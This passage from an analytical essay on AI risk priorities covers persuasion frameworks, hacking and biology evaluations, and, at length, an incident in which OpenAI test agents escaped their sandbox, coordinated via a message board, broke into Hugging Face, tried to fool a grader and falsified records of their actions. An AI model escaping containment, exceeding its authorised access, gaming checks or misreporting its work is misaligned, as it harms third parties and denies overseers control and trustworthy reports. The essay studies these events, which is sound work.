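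Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts opinion by 16 points on a 100-point scale, 40% of the shift lasts until election day, and 2% of voters agree to talk to it. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 16 × 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.13 points. This could matter in an extremely close vote, but it is too small to call mass manipulation.

If half of all voters use the chatbot, the same calculation gives 3.2 points. No campaign's chatbot is likely to have that many users, but a general assistant might, because people come to it with their own questions. Someone who has been getting help from an assistant for several months may also trust it more than a participant trusts an unfamiliar chatbot used for ten minutes, so an experiment could underestimate the effect. The company that runs the assistant, or anyone who can secretly influence what it tells people, may therefore have the greatest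 potential to persuade. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning apply to its customers, and they do not measure how much its own product could persuade people if it were slanted.

None of this shows how many votes a persuasive model would change. A randomised experiment during a real campaign could, but it might influence the election. Its designers would therefore have good reason to keep it small or avoid close races, which would make the results less informative about the cases people worry about most.

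### The return of persuasion as "harmful manipulation"

Persuasion reappeared in OpenAI's documents 13 months after the company removed it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers the same four risks as the EU's code of practice: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

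OpenAI's own priorities had not changed. It still reserved the *Preparedness Framework* for what it considers the most serious risks, and explained that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The new document also covers autonomy, which OpenAI takes into account when it assesses loss of control. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion and long-range autonomy in 2025, but included both in this document, which it wrote for regulators.

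OpenAI sets out three tiers of rising capability there for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. For loss of control, a model in the first tier can complete multi-step tasks but deceives only in narrow cases when prompted to. A model in the third tier works on its own for long periods and may evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and explains that the risk is new as a subject of assessment. It believes that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

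OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory, so the newness of the subject does not fully explain why manipulation has none. OpenAI could have drafted similar tiers for manipulation, with a model that persuades no better than a leaflet in the first, one that matches a professional canvasser in the second, and one that beats any human persuader in the third. These example tiers are invented, and it would be hard to say how much harm each one made likely. But with a rough scale, staff would at least know when to take a closer look.

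The omission also means that outsiders cannot tell what finding about manipulation would lead OpenAI to delay a model. Before OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after its safeguards, it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk and adds a margin of safety. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation.

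Monitoring after release finds some operations. OpenAI exposed the Iranian operation with the invented journalists, for example, but more than a year after its first stories appeared. Monitoring can limit such an operation once somebody notices it, but it cannot prevent the first stories. It also covers only OpenAI's services, so it would miss an operation that ran a freely available model on its own computers.

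In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's document. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Before the company publicly releases a model that has reached a threshold of this kind, it reviews a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

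| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover manipulation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a capability threshold? | No | No | Yes |
| Where is the main safeguard? | Usage rules, the Model Spec and investigations | Mostly monitoring after release | Review before release |

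DeepMind's definition avoids two of the obstacles in OpenAI's criteria. It is based on additional expected harm, so a small effect on each of many people can count, and the harm need not be immediate or beyond repair. The definition also shows that a large developer thought a threshold for manipulation was possible. But the words "substantially" and "severe" leave a lot to the company's judgement, and a threshold that no model ever seems to reach would protect people no better than having none. In April 2026 DeepMind added a lower set of levels "in certain domains" to spot less extreme risks sooner. Flynn and colleagues do not name the domains in the announcement, so it is unclear whether manipulation is among them.

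### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

OpenAI had a chance to reconsider its decision to stop tracking persuasion when it announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the existing text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The company had just found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

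OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its framework by early December. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* page include the new Model Spec and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but not the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and linked to the 2025 version as the basis for it. Until a replacement appears, the tracked categories are still biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

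OpenAI's other statements emphasize keeping control of very capable systems, and persuasion is not a prominent concern in them. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue a certain kind of training. It mentioned that the company was working on a framework to codify such practices, but did not say whether this was the rewritten *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reported that OpenAI has also begun to monitor its most capable models far more closely during training, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, described how the company contains models during research, tests and watches them in internal use, and guards against misuse after release.

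Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each level of capability. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI regards it as its nearest equivalent to a model's IQ. The first level would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

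Limits like these could slow the growth of many dangerous abilities at once, without anyone having to list them all, but they would be less effective against persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, training and instructions increased persuasiveness more than model size did, so a developer could stay below a limit on general capability and still make its model much better at persuading people.

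## Cyber and biology tests as evidence about growing capability

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion but kept tracking hacking and biology. Governments and companies have tested AI more carefully in these two fields than in most others, and people who rank growing capability as the top risk rely heavily on the results.

Their argument holds only if dangerous abilities are rising fast, abilities measured in tests carry over to real attackers, and defences will not keep pace. A rising score harms nobody if attackers can't use the ability outside a test, and a usable ability does little damage if defenders have already fixed the flaws it would exploit. If all three conditions are met, capability growth resembles harm B in the earlier invented example, a rare disaster whose yearly chance kept doubling.

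### How fast hacking ability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Staff set each task's length as the time a human expert would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which they estimate it succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. That is the expert's time, and the model itself might have taken more or less.

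In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a single jump.

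The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests were too easy to measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures software work more broadly, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

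These tasks mostly test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to combine many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

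A later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but ten attempts are too few to be sure that the success rate rose. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would finish exactly three of ten about 17% of the time and exactly six about 16% of the time. The later version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete, and this is better evidence of progress.

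Both simulated networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had taken it over without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

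Luck can't explain this result, although a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still win 12 out of 12 in about one series in 20. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The figure of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is for the fastest run only.

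CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and that the models still exceeded them. The first premise is therefore well supported for hacking. But the progress from The Last Ones to Zero Energy cannot be expressed as a growth rate, because they are different kinds of simulation and AISI has published no common scale for them.

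### What the Critical rating means

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its earlier models had reached only High.

A model qualifies as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. The rating describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, not how likely anyone is to use it this way or how well OpenAI's safeguards would stop them.

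Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included some of the answers. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

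The security firm Irregular tested Astra separately, in cooperation with OpenAI. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, rated easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, rated medium | 15% | 30% |
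| Real systems, rated hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, rated elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with a rating that depends on hardened targets. Part of the difference may come from what "hardened" means. Irregular tested Astra on a browser with one of its main protections switched off, while OpenAI reports that Astra got past that kind of protection in its own expert assessment. But OpenAI's public evidence describes success against only one browser and one operating system, and its definition requires "many" systems. Zero Energy partly supports the second way of qualifying, since the models had only a goal and devised their own methods.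 Whether it counts as a hardened target is debatable, for reasons that also affect how far the result applies to real networks.

### From a simulated network to a real one

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards disabled. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, and one standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. It also had no real users or cloud services, which most companies now rely on. AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though they had no login details. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, and then avoid or outpace anyone who noticed.

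Irregular's last row matters here because Astra was far better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection. A test on an unmonitored network measures the skills that improved but not the ability to avoid detection, so higher scores could overstate the added danger to an organisation with a good security team.

Many organisations do not have one. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.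 The tests therefore leave out some things that would make an attack harder and others that would make it easier, and the balance varies by target.

Records of actual attacks show that criminals and hostile states are using AI, but are weaker evidence of how much these attackers gain from its most advanced abilities. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, because the NCSC issued guidance on such attacks in the same month. One target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. Its payments continued, and the government has not identified the AI tools involved.

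The attackers behind this wave mostly exploited old weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the NCSC found the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably not change attackers' goals but will increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

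A drop in price can still add a lot of risk. At $168 a run, $10,000 would buy about 60 attempts like those on Zero Energy, so a gang that once chose one promising victim could try many. The premise that test results carry over to real attackers is therefore partly true for hacking. Attackers have adopted AI within months, but there is little public evidence that they have used it to do what Astra did in the tests.

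### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the main worry is that AI could help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. Written tests can't settle this, because laboratory work also requires manual skill and practice. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless substitutes for steps in making a virus.

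In the trial, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people and five people, so a single participant could have removed the difference. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. AI would have had to raise the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

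The separate tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The group with AI did better on four of the five. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing that chance by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If the 1.4 multiplier applied separately to three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by 1.4³, or about 2.7.

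The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from those models, and it did not test later ones. A newer model might correct the mistakes that stopped people in 2025, for example by looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and explaining the likely cause. Or the main obstacle might be unsteady hands and lack of practice, which a better model would do little to fix. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

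AISI researchers found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This finding and the trial's can both be true, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. Someone who had laboratory skills but no plan might gain more from AI than the novices in the trial did.

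For biology, then, the premise that test results carry over to real attackers is unproven, but developers have acted without waiting for proof. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology and before Hong and colleagues had any results. That was sensible, because a trial takes many months.

### Whether defenders can keep pace

A model that can break into a program can also help the program's owner find the flaw first. Astra discovered unknown flaws in widely used software during the tests, and OpenAI and Irregular are reporting them to the people who can fix them. Once a supplier has fixed a flaw and customers have installed the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, even with a more capable model. Defenders can also search their own systems with full access and without having to hide.

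Defenders may also get the best models first. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. According to Haigh, AISI's work suggests that models anyone can download are 4 to 6 months behind the most capable ones. He expects downloadable models to match Astra at hacking during 2027. Defenders have until then to find and fix the vulnerabilities that Astra-level models can exploit, because people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

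Until then, attackers have to get around the safeguards on the restricted models. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. At Astra's rate, if refusal were the only barrier and each try were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks suspicious activity, which should lower that chance, but it admits that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

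Getting people to install the fixes is harder. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes how the energy sector still depends on old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protection.

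The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within the next few months. A bank with a large security staff could probably do that. A rural hospital that can't switch off its scanners during the day probably couldn't, even if an AI model gave it a perfect list of repairs. Well-funded defenders may therefore gain as much from AI as attackers do, while poorly maintained organisations fall further behind, so the premise that defences won't keep pace is too general.

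Defenders need longer to recover from a mistake in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can release a patch overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and make, and health workers have to give it to one person at a time.

### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who examined the 78 election fakes, have made the best-known case against treating capability growth as the main danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades while people remain in control.

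Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the outside world. A model might design a perfect attack on a water company and still have no power over the company's pumps, because power also requires access, money, permission or somebody's cooperation. People decide how much of each to give a system when they deploy it, so Narayanan and Kapoor think most risk arises at deployment. Deployment is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to test a new tool, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them.

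In the essay, the two researchers also argue against relying on models to refuse dangerous requests, because a request often doesn't show how the output will be used. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The researchers would put the main defences where the harm would occur, such as in email filters and software updates, and make society more resilient generally. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' security.

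Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, in part because people use it at work without waiting for approval. They also expect AI to do research and solve practical problems itself, which could shorten the kind of delays that slowed the spread of electricity and make the history of earlier inventions a poor guide to AI's.

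Both sides can accept that test scores are rising fast. They disagree mainly about whether the abilities that tests measure carry over to the real world, and how quickly. The answer also affects the premise about defences, because slow deployment would give defenders time to prepare.

The critics have the stronger argument on hacking. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come largely from caution, regulation and the difficulty of changing large organisations. A criminal gang has no regulator to satisfy and can try a new tool immediately, but the hospital it attacks may need a year to replace an old server. Slow adoption can therefore increase the danger by delaying defenders more than attackers. The two researchers are right, though, that attackers need more than a capable model. They have to break in, stay unnoticed and turn the access into money or damage, and the finding that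 recent attackers mostly used old weaknesses suggests that these practical steps still matter.

Their case is stronger in biology, where the novices had capable advisers and still mostly failed at the lab work. Anyone who ranks AI-assisted biological weapons first has to rely more on the size of the possible harm than on demonstrated uplift. That can be a good reason, but concern about hacking is supported by fast-rising test scores.

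Counts of serious attacks would do more to settle the dispute about hacking than more simulated networks, which both sides already expect models to solve. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, just before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. If the next count is several times higher and investigators trace much of the increase to AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that power lags far behind capability will be hard to defend. A count close to 80, after a year in which models like Astra became available to anyone, would be strong evidence for their view.

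## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable model has little power until people give it access and permission. In July 2026, AI agents took access that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some of the agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long accounts of it.

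### From a missing file to a break-in

The behaviour started two months earlier, in ordinary training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents without internet access. The agent kept working and tried, unsuccessfully, to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent needed a file it did not have and left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

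An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the server this way, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board.

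The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board on the rebuilt server.

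About 1,200 agents used the new board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the report after six days at OpenAI's offices.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the code. But the public paper describing the test said that a grader would check this, and the agents assumed so in their written reasoning. They spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and some of them searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. METR concludes that the search for these clues was the main motive for the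 attack, whereas early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), reported that the models were looking for answers to the test.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that were exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents used these logins together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then broke into OpenAI's own research network, and OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

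The 700 agents that took part were a small share of those OpenAI had launched, but 58% of those on the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Most of the agents that did not take part had never found the board, so their absence is little evidence that they would have refused.

METR's account is stronger on what the agents did than on why they did it. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. But agents running on Sol had carried out about 5% of the attack, with agents running on an unreleased research model carrying out the rest. The investigators admit they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

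### Which parts needed skill

The attack needed capable models, freedom to act and weak containment, but not every step needed all three. The table sorts the main steps by what each mostly depended on. This sorting is an interpretation of the two reports, neither of which divides the incident this way.

| Step | What it mostly depended on |
|---|---|
| Leaving messages for other agents | Weak containment: the agents shared a server, and permission to install software was enough |
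| Reaching the internet | Skill: agents found unknown flaws in the server |
| Finding Hugging Face logins | Freedom: the logins were public, and agents had days to look |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Skill: agents found and combined more unknown flaws |
| Continuing for days | Freedom: no person had to approve any step |
| Going unnoticed at OpenAI | Weak containment: the relevant monitoring was switched off |

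Without the skill to find new flaws, the agents would have stayed on the server, however long they ran. But autonomy also added to their skill. METR thinks the group achieved some results that no single agent of similar ability could have, partly because some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Testing one agent at a time would therefore underestimate what a thousand of them can do together.

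Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. It also found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. OpenAI had left these protections out to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI produced both findings itself, after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

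Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents, since a single agent started the message board in July. If 5% of 20,000 unprotected agents would try to break out, the protections would reduce the number from 1,000 to 10.

Intent is harder to classify than skill or freedom. The agents understood their instructions to use only the specified flaw, but they disobeyed them. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. Another stopped because the attack might harm real systems, then continued when a different agent posted "GO". A few declined to take part.

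There is little sign of malice either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that the agents were trying to deceive the grader and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a false record can mislead people too, and in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

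OpenAI calls the underlying problem reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. This explanation requires only that training made a high score influence the agents' actions more than the rules for getting one did. It could be correct even if the agents had no wish to do harm, or no wishes at all.

### An early warning, or a badly run test

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees the attack as a warning about loss of control. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis, who leads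 Google DeepMind, called such incidents early warning shots. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he said that current systems could not yet do damage on the scale he fears, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, goes further, suggesting in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that this major warning might be the last.

These warnings assume that models will keep getting better at hacking, and conclude that the damage will grow if the models remain as likely to overstep limits. That conclusion depends heavily on the tendency staying the same, and developers can reduce it through training. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken.

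The July attack also differed from Amodei's botnet in that the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. When a large group of agents stopped running, the attack shrank at once. To take over the internet for good, agents would have to keep running after their developer switched them off.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who come to AI from debates about climate and nuclear power, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the models learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing power and a poorly secured environment, and turned off its usual safeguards. The writers think talk of rogue AI distracts from the more obvious danger of people misusing these tools.

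OpenAI's evidence supports much of this. The company found that probing for weaknesses and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training rewarded some of the probing. But behaviour that comes from training can still be harmful. People who worry about loss of control also expect such behaviour to come from training, so the two sides disagree less about the cause than about how easily developers can remove the behaviour.

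There is less support for the claim that every high-profile incident took place while developers were testing a model's limits. The OpenAI incident began with a spreadsheet and a missing file, and agents have also done damage in ordinary commercial use. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records how a coding agent wiped the data of a company that makes rental management software, causing a 30-hour outage. That agent had misinterpreted a routine task, so the case shows that autonomous agents can do damage in deployment, but not that they knowingly break rules there.

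A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs the company missed or did not act on. The decision to let the June test continue was an ordinary human mistake. Other developers have had similar accidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

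But "misconfigured" describes OpenAI's case less well, because the company had checked the environment beforehand and the agents got out through unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Although poor containment let the agents out in July, it does not explain why they kept trying.

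### What would separate the explanations

Before METR reported on the attack, it had set out the questions that a full inquiry into such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, they include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded these three questions from its investigation, although answering them would do the most to settle the dispute.

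Researchers could partly answer this question by putting the same model in a better-sealed environment, giving it impossible tasks, telling it that it may stop, and counting how often it still tries to get out. If the attempts almost disappear, the Breakthrough Journal writers are largely right, and clearer instructions and ordinary engineering can deal with most of the problem. If the attempts continue, or the model finds new routes when researchers close the old ones, Amodei's concern is much better founded. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has closed off access to it and METR could not use it.

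ITWeb describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work, and split the key into pieces to get past security controls. That resembles the July behaviour on a small scale. If agents with all their normal safeguards regularly did this for paying customers, that would be more convincing evidence than any test, because the behaviour would be hard to attribute to test conditions.

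### How priorities changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework*, which since 2025 had treated long-range autonomy only as a research subject. Axios reported that the company insisted these steps were not just a reaction to the attack. The steps also followed OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, so it isn't possible to say how much of the pause was due to autonomy and how much to capability.

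Other changes deal with autonomy more directly. When OpenAI trains or tests a model with tools, it now requires automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Development continued, and by 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

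On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

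The essay lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption among the serious risks of AI. That passage does not mention deepfakes, fraud or false information. Like the employees' letter in July, it shows how much less prominent generated content had become among the concerns that company leaders raised, though Amodei did not call it unimportant.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump refused a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie's view that people who think they can control the speed are deluding themselves. US states have been more active than the president. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,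 has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large models.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. He also proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

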